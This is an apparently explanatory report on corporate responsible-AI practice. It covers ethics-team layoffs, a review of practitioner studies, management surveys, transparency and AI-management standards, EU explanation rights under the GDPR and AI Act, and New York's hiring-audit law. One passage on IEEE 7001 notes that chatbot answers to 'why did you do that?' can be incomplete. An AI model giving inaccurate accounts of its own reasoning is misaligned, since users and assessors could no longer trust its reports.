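Former members of Microsoft's Ethics and Society team disputed that others could take over their work. They told the newsletter Platformer that product teams often could not see how the Office's principles applied to them, and that Ethics and Society had existed to show them. Platformer also obtained a recording of a meeting in October 2022, after Microsoft had reduced the team. In it, a vice-president said that Scott, who co-leads the Responsible AI Council, and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, were applying very strong pressure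 to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly.

Meta's explanation is plausible. A specialist who works beside the engineers may catch a problem earlier than one in a separate department, but will also report to a manager who has a launch date to meet. Neither Meta nor its critics published evidence on which effect was stronger.

Twitter's responsible AI team had published findings that embarrassed the company. In 2021 the team reported that Twitter's tool for cropping photographs favoured women over men and white people over Black people. It then offered prizes to outsiders who could find other harms in the tool. The layoffs largely ended this kind of disclosure at Twitter.

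### What 161 studies of practitioners found

Famous cases may give a misleading picture of the industry. The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), in which Deng, Balayn and colleagues reviewed 161 studies dating from 2019 to August 2025. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computing and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed studies that gathered evidence from people who work on AI in industry.

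Most of the evidence is what practitioners say about their own work. Interviews were the main method in 106 studies, with an average of 27 participants. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and two ran controlled experiments. Most participants came from the United States and Europe, including many from the United Kingdom, and only nine studies included anyone from Asia. Deng and colleagues give conflicting figures for the American share, 130 of the 161 studies in one place and 38 percent in another. Most of the studies concern predictive models, such as loan scores, so the findings may not hold for companies that build chatbots.

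Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written studies that qualified for the review. They know the subject well, but most work in the industry they are assessing. Their conclusions are critical enough to suggest that this did not make them too generous.

Studies from before 2023 describe fairness testing as something a few concerned employees did on their own initiative. Some found bias "by happenstance", and one group had instructions to respond to public calamities and ideally avoid them, but none to look for harmful bias. Later studies describe regular testing procedures, and some teams now consider possible bias while still deciding what a model should predict.

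Work on explanations changed in a similar way. Earlier practitioners improvised their own methods. More recently, German practitioners described formal requirements from regulators, clients and their companies' policies. Some teams have adapted SHAP and LIME to show the features that matter most to the people reading the explanation.

Documentation used to be patchy or absent because nobody rewarded it. Some employers now count it in performance reviews, and some teams keep databases of user-reported failures. Practitioners still complain that standards differ between teams, that nobody is clearly responsible for the documents, and that models change faster than people can document them.

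Much of this comparison over time is between different people at different companies, so part of the apparent progress may reflect who agreed to take part. In one study that avoids this problem, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the industry had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. But more testing and paperwork do not prove that products harm fewer people, and hardly any of the studies could measure that.

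The barriers have changed less. More than 120 of the studies found that practitioners lacked knowledge or training, even when responsible AI was their job. In one study, participants tried to make a model fair by deleting the column that recorded people's sex, which often fails because other columns can still reveal it. In another, many practitioners ran every fairness test in a toolkit without understanding the tests, then picked some to justify the model. Reasonable tests can give conflicting results, as they did for COMPAS, so choosing one after seeing the results can make almost any model look fair.

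More than 120 studies also found that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than building and launching products. Teams had too few people and worked to product managers' deadlines. Small companies struggled most. Even in finance, recruitment and healthcare, where laws already forbid discrimination, some companies formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the skill to do it.

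Over 100 studies reported that guidelines and tools were too general for the job. Most fairness toolkits examine a finished model's predictions, but the important choice may come earlier, as when a bank decides to predict missed payments rather than whether a customer can afford the loan. Responsibility can also be lost when one company supplies a model to another. The supplier may want to test it for bias, but only the customer has the necessary personal data.

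In a 2022 survey described by Deng and colleagues, Jakesch and colleagues compared AI practitioners with a representative sample of the American public and a group of paid online workers. The public gave transparency, accountability and privacy higher priority than practitioners did, while practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of a system's performance. Companies that leave disclosure decisions to their technical staff will probably disclose less than the public would choose, although people who value transparency in a survey may never read a model card.

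Regulation was one of the most effective arguments practitioners could use with their managers, sometimes even before a law took effect. Deng and colleagues warn that regulation can also produce symbolic compliance, in which a company adopts procedures that look good to a court without changing what it does. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found this pattern after American companies set up personnel departments in response to anti-discrimination law. Deng and colleagues think something similar may already be happening with AI.

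### What managers report

The *AI Index Report 2026* compares two surveys in which Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked managers similar questions. The first sampled more than 750 leaders in 38 countries, according to McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*. The second sampled about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). The respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment. Neither survey covered China.

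| Share of respondents | 2024 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Have no responsible AI policies | 24% | 11% |
| Give main responsibility to a dedicated AI governance role | 14% | 17% |
| Give nobody main responsibility | 9% | 5% |
| Name gaps in knowledge and training as an obstacle | 51% | 59% |
| Name limited resources or budget | 45% | 48% |
| Name uncertainty about regulation | 40% | 41% |
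| Name lack of executive support | 16% | 14% |

AI Index data show that the share of organisations giving a governance role the main responsibility rose by three percentage points in 2025. Information security departments still have that responsibility more often, at 21 percent of organisations. The summary at the front of the chapter makes the rise sound larger, stating that governance roles "grew 17%".

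More organisations named a lack of knowledge as an obstacle even as more adopted policies. This may be a good sign, since a company often discovers what its staff do not know only when it asks them to follow a policy. The finding also agrees with the studies of practitioners. The surveys and those studies differ sharply on management support. Only 14 percent of survey respondents named a lack of executive support as an obstacle, but most of the studies found that companies gave the work low priority. The survey respondents run AI governance or decide on AI investment, so they may not notice a lack of support that they help to create.

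Respondents to the surveys also said which risks were relevant to their organisation and which it was actively trying to reduce. The share that considered inaccuracy relevant rose from 60 to 74 percent, while the share fell from 40 to 36 percent for explainability and from 34 to 30 percent for fairness. Only 23 percent were trying to reduce explainability risks, and 22 percent fairness risks. Companies therefore seem to be giving less weight to the concerns that started the movement and more to errors and cyberattacks, which can cost the companies themselves money. The two samples differed, so small changes may mean little, but explainability and fairness fell on both questions.

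According to McKinsey, organisations that put a governance role or an audit and ethics team in charge scored 2.6 on average on its four-point scale of responsible AI practice, compared with 1.8 for those with nobody clearly in charge. McKinsey also found that organisations spending at least $25 million on responsible AI were more likely to profit from AI. This does not show that the spending caused the profit, because companies that are already successful can more easily afford such spending. McKinsey sells advice on AI, so it has an interest in concluding that the spending pays.

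### The dispute over the "gap" between principles and practice

People in the field usually describe the problem inside companies as a gap between principles and practice. On this view, companies know roughly what they should do but lack the means, so researchers should supply toolkits, checklists and frameworks. There is evidence for this gap. Ruster cites a study by Bughin that found large companies tended to write elaborate principles but seldom put them fully into practice. An older study of America's 1,000 largest companies, as listed in 1994, found that most had adopted ethics codes, which cost little, but varied greatly in how far they acted on them.

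In *The Gaps that Never Were*, Ruster and Davis (2025) argue that the metaphor of bridging a gap between principles and practices is misleading. It implies that the two are separate, that work proceeds in a line from one to the other, and that neither changes. The three startups they studied developed principles and practices as part of the same work, moving back and forth between them, and the companies' values changed with time and circumstances. If they are right, another toolkit that turns fixed principles into tasks may not reflect how such companies decide what to do.

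Three startups that were already working on the problem are a small and favourable sample. In a startup, the person who writes the principles may also build the product. At Microsoft, a central office writes the Standard and thousands of engineers apply it, and former Ethics and Society staff described colleagues who could not connect the principles to their products. "Gap" seems a fair word for that, but it is less useful when a company understands its principles and decides to launch anyway.

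That possibility is closer to Ruster's own argument about why tools have not solved the problem. From the literature, Ruster identifies four common barriers: the belief that technology is neutral, employees' lack of power to act, the division of work into parts that leaves nobody responsible for the whole, and organisational culture. Ruster then uses a framework by Nabavi and Browne, which distinguishes four places where someone can try to change a system. The bank's loan model can illustrate them:

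| Where the change occurs | Example at the bank |
|---|---|
| Parameters: the settings of the algorithm | Lower the score that an applicant needs |
| Processes: technical and social procedures, and feedback | Send complaints from refused applicants to the engineers |
| Pathways: rules, incentives and flows of information | Let a reviewer delay the launch without losing a bonus |
| Purpose: aims and assumptions | Ask whether the bank should use a score to refuse people at all |

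The barriers occur in all four places, but technical methods do not reach all of them. A fairness toolkit can show the bank that its cut-off refuses too many creditworthy women and help it choose a better one, but it cannot give the employee who ran the test the authority to hold back the product. Ruster therefore wants companies to work on their culture and accountability while continuing to use technical tools.

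The studies of practitioners support this argument fairly well, because complaints about time, staff and authority continued even as toolkits became much more common after 2023. They provide less evidence that the alternatives work. Deng and colleagues discuss a proposal for algorithm review boards, which are modelled on the committees that approve medical research and could include outsiders in decisions about high-stakes systems. Such boards are still rare, and those that exist often lack the authority or resources to change a product.

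## Standards for transparency and AI management, from 2021

Microsoft's reviewers judge its products by rules that Microsoft wrote. A bank that wants to compare Microsoft with another supplier needs rules that both companies follow, and these usually come from technical standards. A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out agreed requirements or advice for a product, test or way of working. To claim that it meets the standard, a company must satisfy the requirements, which normally contain the word "shall", but it may ignore the advice, which contains "should".

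The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards together. National standards bodies send experts to their joint committee and vote on the drafts. The IEEE, an association of engineers, relies on volunteers. Europe has two linked organisations of its own, CEN and CENELEC. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes guidance on AI that many companies treat as a standard.

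Standards are usually voluntary, but the bank can require its suppliers to follow one by writing it into their contracts. A supplier can also pay a certification body, an outside firm, to inspect it and issue a certificate if it meets the standard. Laws can add a further incentive. A 2025 Texas law, for example, offers a defence to companies that discover a violation through their own reviews and otherwise follow NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework.

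The European Union goes further by giving some standards legal effect. Since 1985 its product laws have stated broad requirements and left the technical details to standards. As the European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026, it asks CEN and CENELEC to write a "harmonised standard", reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the cited standard then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it meets the corresponding legal duties.

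### IEEE 7001 and its graded levels

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) described how a working group drafting a standard tried to make transparency testable, although it cannot be measured with an instrument as energy use can. Winfield and colleagues believed the draft was the first attempt at a standard on transparency. IEEE approved the final version, IEEE 7001-2021, in December 2021.

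The draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that means something to the person who receives it. It names five groups of recipients: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A system gets a separate score for each group, from 0 to 5. For each level, an assessor has only to decide whether a particular feature is present. These are shortened versions of the levels for robots:

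| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explains how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device records the scene around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual takes the form of an interactive simulation | A time-stamped log records sensor readings, users' commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | The robot can answer "why did you just do that?" | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
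| 4 | The robot can answer "what would you do if …?" | The log also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | The designers also supply tools for visualising the log |

Winfield and colleagues scored an imaginary teddy bear called RoboTED, which has cameras for eyes, motorised limbs and a chatbot. For users it meets levels 1 and 2. Its manual warns parents that a child may become addicted to the toy or come to believe it cares for them, and the company provides an interactive guide online. For accident investigators it scores 2, because it keeps the basic log. The original design had no log, which would have made an accident almost impossible to investigate. An ethical risk assessment found the omission, and the researchers assumed in their scoring that the company had corrected it.

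The same scheme can also guide design. For an imaginary hospital vacuum cleaner, the researchers specified a level 3 log but not level 4, because the machine has few behaviours and does not learn. Usefully, its maker has to justify stopping at level 3.

When the researchers wrote, robots that could explain themselves were beyond the state of the art. A teddy bear with a current chatbot could fluently answer "why did you just do that?", but only honest information meets the standard. Anthropic's experiments with hints showed that such answers can be incomplete, so an assessor who checked only that the toy replied would award level 3 too easily.

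A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group. A robot with a decent manual and no other transparency features would therefore comply, and Winfield and colleagues warn that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading. They want companies to report the full set of scores.

The scheme covers both robots and loan scores, but it suits robots better. A refused loan applicant, who does not use the bank's model, fits most closely into the general public group. The levels for that group begin with a system identifying itself as a machine and continue with warnings and information about the data it collects. Explanations of a system's actions come under the levels for users.

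### The NIST framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions. Take the supplier of the hiring screener described earlier, which passes 30 percent of men and 21 percent of women:

- **Govern:** Managers decide who answers for the risks of AI and how much risk the company will accept. They also keep a list of its AI systems. This function supports the other three.
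- **Map:** The team describes what the screener is for, whom it affects and where its knowledge runs out, for example with applicants returning from long career breaks.
- **Measure:** The team tests the screener, including its pass rates for men and women, and records the methods and results.
- **Manage:** The company decides what to do about the gap, monitors the screener in use, and tells customers and affected communities about errors.

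The framework includes transparency as one of the qualities of trustworthy AI and also addresses it through the records that each function produces. NIST distinguishes transparency from explainability and interpretability. Transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability can show how the system reached a decision, and interpretability can show why it did so and what the output means for the user.

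The framework sets no limit on the gap between men and women, and it lets the supplier keep most of the records private. Because each organisation chooses its own tolerance for risk, the supplier could carry out all four functions conscientiously and still sell the screener unchanged. NIST intended this flexibility, which lets a hospital and a games company use the same document. Because of it, a customer learns very little from a supplier's claim to follow the framework without also seeing the records.

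In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The effect on the screener would depend on how broadly NIST interpreted "diversity, equity and inclusion". The framework lists managing harmful bias as one of the qualities of trustworthy AI. Deleting a few phrases would leave that quality intact, but a wider revision could remove the main reason for comparing men's and women's pass rates. This is a weakness of government guidance, since a new administration can order an agency to rewrite it.

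### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard. It sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, much as the older ISO 9001 does for quality. If the screener's supplier applies for a certificate, an auditor first reads its documents, then interviews staff and examines a sample of records. The auditor would look for evidence such as:

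- a policy on AI that senior managers have approved, and named people with responsibility for it
- an assessment of the risks, and another of the screener's possible effects on individuals and groups
- a "statement of applicability", which goes through the standard's list of 38 controls and justifies any that the supplier leaves out
- records of the training data, tests and monitoring
- information for customers, a way for outsiders to report harm, and a plan for telling users about incidents
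- the results of the supplier's internal audits, and proof that it corrected the faults they found

Suppose the supplier's assessment records that women pass the screener less often than men. Managers discuss the gap, decide to accept it for now and set a date to review it. The auditor could find this in order and recommend a certificate, even if a court later found the screener discriminatory. The standard requires the supplier to have a sound procedure for dealing with such a gap, but it sets no limit on how large the gap can be.

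A reasonable case for auditing a supplier's procedures is that a product test covers only one version of a model, and the supplier may release another next month. Good procedures should catch faults in each new version, including ones nobody had thought of at the time of the audit, but this depends on the supplier recording the right things.

*Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers often do not log the information auditors need. The study examined 85 public GitHub projects that showed some concern for responsible AI. Of 5,733 calls to specialised software for responsible AI, 89 percent concerned privacy and 2 percent fairness. The projects did not routinely log measures of fairness, privacy or explainability, including SHAP values, and auditors cannot later inspect results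 that were not saved. Companies' internal systems may differ from public code, but projects chosen for their concern with responsible AI should have done better than most.

Certification rules forbid a company from putting a management-system certification mark on a product in a way that suggests the product itself has passed. A sales page can still say "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" beside a picture of the screener, and a buyer may take this as proof that the screener is safe or fair. A careful buyer would ask which parts of the business the certificate covers and ask to see the statement of applicability and the pass rates.

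In the survey that Stanford HAI and McKinsey ran for the 2026 AI Index, 36 percent of organisations said that ISO/IEC 42001 had influenced their decisions on responsible AI, and 33 percent named the NIST framework. More organisations named the EU's privacy law (60 percent) and its AI Act (43 percent). The share naming the OECD's principles fell from 21 to 16 percent in a year, but ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework were new options on the questionnaire and may have drawn some answers away. Being influenced by a standard is much easier than earning a certificate, so these figures are a poor guide to how many organisations have one.

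### Standards for the documents themselves

ISO/IEC 12792, published in 2025, is a taxonomy for documenting AI systems. It defines the kinds of information that people may need about a system, covering the setting in which it works, the system as a whole, its models and its datasets, and relates them to the needs of different readers. If two suppliers describe their applicant-screening systems under its headings, a retailer can compare them item by item. This is difficult with model cards, which developers now write in their own ways. The taxonomy makes missing items easy to spot, but using it does not establish whether a supplier has tested enough groups of applicants.

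In 2025, NIST began a pilot project in which it collects public comments, writes a preliminary text called a "zero draft" and passes it to a standards body to develop. One of the first subjects was the documentation of datasets and models, which datasheets and model cards have covered since 2018. A standard could turn their suggested questions into requirements, although suppliers would still need a reason to adopt it.

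### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and lending. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission asked them for standards in 2023 and revised the request in 2025, after the Act had become law.

The Commission also concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system, finding that the two differed fundamentally in their overall aims and definitions of risk. ISO's management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it by the likelihood and severity of harm. A screening tool that unfairly rejects good applicants but never loses its supplier a customer might be a small risk under ISO's definition and a serious one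 under the Act's. The contrast is only partial, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of effects on people.

JTC 21 therefore had to write a new standard, along with others on subjects such as risk management, and the work fell behind. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their scope, level of detail and how they fitted together. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, an AI standards group, described heated disputes among the hundreds of experts over working methods, participation and governance. In *What happened*, Smith also blamed the complexity of the task, the need for agreement in an unusually large and diverse committee, and legal requirements that no international standard had addressed.

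The first standard appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as setting requirements for the quality management systems of AI providers in any sector. The Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October, according to the Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. The screener's supplier can now follow EN 18286 and claim the presumption of conformity for its quality management. That presumption does not cover the Act's requirements for the screener's data, accuracy or transparency.

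The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had already postponed the duties for high-risk systems, citing the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The Commission could write its own substitute rules, called common specifications, but told the Ombudsman in February that it did not plan to do so at that stage.

### Who writes the standards and who can read them

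In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients.

The Commission replied that turning law into technical rules requires industry's expertise, and that companies are the main users of the result. It also disputed the charge of domination. According to a March 2025 questionnaire, more than half of the committee's experts came from civil society organisations, public authorities and academia or were independent. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the group responsible for the quality management standard, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to it from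 the beginning. The EU helps fund such participation, and ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds.

These are substantial points, but outsiders cannot check the most important one because the questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission has no official statistics on whom the experts represent, and the platform's membership list shows only which national body appointed each person. "Independent" experts may include consultants with industry clients, which is why the campaigners wanted the clients' names. Even a head count would not show how much influence each group has, because a large company can afford to send someone to every meeting for years. The Commission acknowledged that civil society groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

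Another complaint is that many finished standards are not free to read. Standards bodies sell them, including EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001, to fund their work. A rejected applicant would have to buy the document to learn what the screener's supplier had promised to do. By contrast, NIST's framework is free, and IEEE has offered free access to IEEE 7001 since 2023. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the ones requested in that case. The Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards once it has cited them, which should now include EN 18286.

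The Commission considers drafts and minutes different because they have no legal effect and their release would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. In an April letter, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants. Her inquiry ended on 25 November with no finding of maladministration by the Commission. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published two days later, reports that she still asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards are developed.

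The Commission also argued that anyone can comment on a draft during its public enquiry. That safeguard weakened in October 2025, when CEN and CENELEC adopted a temporary fast track. As CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains, a draft that does well in the enquiry can skip the final vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. Companies could therefore use a standard to show that they comply with the law even after a consumer group has spotted a serious fault in it.

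Openness matters more when a committee decides questions of value. Engineering skill could not settle the dispute between Northpointe and ProPublica over what makes a risk score fair. Under the checklist the Commission uses to review standards, the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices and the tests should be reproducible. To meet these requirements, a fairness standard would have to choose a measure of fairness, so the committee would be making a decision that many people would expect a parliament to make.

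The Commission responds that elected bodies keep control. The law sets the requirements, the Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to one after citation. These powers are real, but they apply mostly after the experts have finished, and the Commission says it is not allowed to interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. A committee could avoid the problem by leaving the choice of measure to each company, as NIST's framework does, but then the supplier of the hiring screener would choose the fairness test its own product has to pass.

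## Legal rights to know about automated decisions and AI-made content, from 2018

A bank can write a standard into its contract with a supplier, but the people it scores have no such contract, so their right to information comes from the law. In Europe, that right comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Newer laws require suppliers to tell employers how well a hiring tool works, and require companies to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot and to mark AI-generated images.

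### The dispute over a right to explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone a loan. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their side and ask for a human to step in. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to tell people, without being asked, that it makes such decisions and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 entitles people to the same information on request.

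The GDPR mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in recital 71, not in any of these articles. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the regulation but create no rights by themselves. In 2016, Oxford researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman nonetheless wrote that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation", and the idea spread quickly among computer scientists.

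Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted to put the right to an explanation in an article, but the negotiators had left it in the recital. Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation collects data, before it has decided anything, so the information can only describe the system in general. Since Article 15 uses the same words, they thought it should mean the same thing. On this reading, a bank could tell every applicant that it considers income, debts and missed payments, and it would not have to tell a refused applicant anything more.

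Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed later that year. A person can use Article 15 before or after a decision, and Selbst and Powles argued that information is "meaningful" only if it helps her to exercise her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. The applicant could not tell from the bank's general list whether it had refused her the loan because of her debts or a clerical error, so the list would fail that test.

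### How the EU's highest court answered

The GDPR's wording left a loophole, because the company that calculates a score is often not the one that acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sold a lender a credit score for a woman called OQ in court papers, and the lender refused her a loan. When OQ asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms. Citing trade secrecy, it would not say which facts it used or how it weighted them, and it said its customers made the actual decisions.

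The case gave the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) its first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). In its SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU (2023) held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the duty to give the consumer information would fall on the bank alone, even though SCHUFA held that information and the bank did not.

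The same reasoning should apply to the supplier of a hiring screener if employers nearly always follow its scores. It helps an applicant less if the recruiter seriously weighs the score against other evidence, and an outsider will find it hard to learn whether the recruiter did so.

The CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused CK, an Austrian customer, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her unable to pay. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that, despite the refusal, suggested very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she was entitled to more information. The agency sent nothing further, but the city of Vienna, which was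 responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough.

CK sued again, and the Viennese court appointed an expert to work out what information the agency had to give her. The expert's list included the formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's explanation.

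The CJEU found that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. The company must describe concisely and clearly the procedure and principles it actually applied, even if the system is complicated. Neither the formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because most people could not follow them. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if facts about her had been different. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, a method that Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed with another colleague in the same year that they denied the right existed.

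The CJEU held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. It also held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The European approach is closer to Pasquale's "qualified transparency" than that of the American courts in the Loomis and Houston cases, which let the owners keep their formulas secret.

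These rulings largely vindicate Selbst and Powles, but the right they establish is narrow and slow to enforce. CK, whose case concerned a €10 phone contract, won in Austria in 2019 but was still waiting for an adequate explanation more than five years later. The right also covers only one person's result, so it would not reveal a gap between men's and women's pass rates. An applicant who receives a clear explanation has little means of checking that it is true unless a court investigates.

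*Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues for rights to evidence as well as explanations, and sorts disputes over algorithms by how much access the claimants had. In one case with full access, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission obtained $365,000 from the tutoring company iTutorGroup over age discrimination. Drivers who challenged Uber and Lyft over deactivated accounts had no access and lost. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the drivers lost because of agreements that sent their disputes to private arbitration, so better evidence about the algorithm might not have helped them.

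### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act covers systems that help people make decisions as well as those that make decisions in their place. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" uses, which include sorting CVs and scoring people for credit. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, one reason for the law is that opaque systems can hide unfair treatment of job applicants and others.

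Article 13 sets out what a supplier must tell the organisation that uses its system. The instructions for a hiring screener, for example, would have to state its purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may cause harm and how people should supervise it. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups of people, a breakdown that Mitchell and colleagues wanted in model cards but developers seldom supplied. The employer receives this information, but Article 13 gives applicants no right to see it.

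Article 26 requires employers to tell applicants that they use a high-risk system to make decisions about them or to help make them. Article 86 lets someone seriously affected by such a decision ask the employer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a recruiter also considered the application, so it closes much of the gap that the GDPR leaves. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

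Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Providers must also put a machine-readable mark in the sound, images, video and text that their systems generate, with an exception for ordinary editing help such as correcting spelling. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, a realistic imitation of a real person, place or event, must disclose it, although the rule is lighter for satire and art. The same duty applies to AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, as a newspaper does for its articles.

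The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law that cited late standards as a reason for delay, changed some of these dates and left others alone:

| Duty | Who must act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use of a high-risk system (Article 13) | Supplier | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
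| Notice that a high-risk system is involved in a decision (Article 26) | Employer, bank or other deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Notice that a person is dealing with AI (Article 50) | Provider | 2 August 2026, not delayed |
| Disclosure of deepfakes and some AI-written text (Article 50) | Publisher | 2 August 2026, not delayed |
| Machine-readable marks (Article 50) | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
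| Explanation of an individual decision (Article 86) | Employer, bank or other deployer | 2 August 2026 on paper, but see below |

The Omnibus did not amend Article 86, so the right to an explanation formally took effect in August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A court could reasonably conclude that nobody can use Article 86 before then. The GDPR right does not depend on these dates.

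The Act's high-risk rules will apply to a screener first sold before 2 December 2027 only after a significant change to its design. Until then, the supplier can keep selling copies of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change, but private employers' screeners have no such deadline. A supplier could therefore postpone its duties indefinitely by avoiding significant changes, which makes it important whether retraining a model on new job applications counts as one.

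The law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the European Commission has published guidelines on Article 50, and that a voluntary code of practice covers the marking of AI-made content. The first draft of the code, from December 2025, called for providers to combine several techniques, such as a note in the file's metadata and a watermark in the content itself, because no single technique was reliable enough. It also proposed a common icon for visible labels. Unlike following a harmonised standard, signing the code does not create a presumption that a company complies with the law. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give the code general legal force.

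It is too early to judge how well companies follow Article 50. It began to apply only in August 2026, and providers of older generators had until 2 December to add the marks.

### New York's published audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary of it and notify applicants. It was the first law to require audits of this kind for commercial software.

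The audits use the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. For the hiring screener described earlier, the ratio for women is 0.70, below the federal warning level of 0.80. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish that ratio and keep using the screener.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to half an hour each. In the autumn of 2023, the students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit.

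The researchers could not say how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Employers judge this themselves, and outsiders cannot see how they decide. Two companies can buy the same screening tool, and only the one that admits to relying on it heavily has to publish an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The title *Null Compliance* refers to this situation, in which a missing report does not show whether an employer has broken the law.

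Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad result. The city can fine them up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but a published ratio below 0.80 could help applicants or the federal government sue them for discrimination, which could cost much more. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.80. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market score below 0.80, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. If the auditors are right, the published audits make hiring software look fairer than it is.

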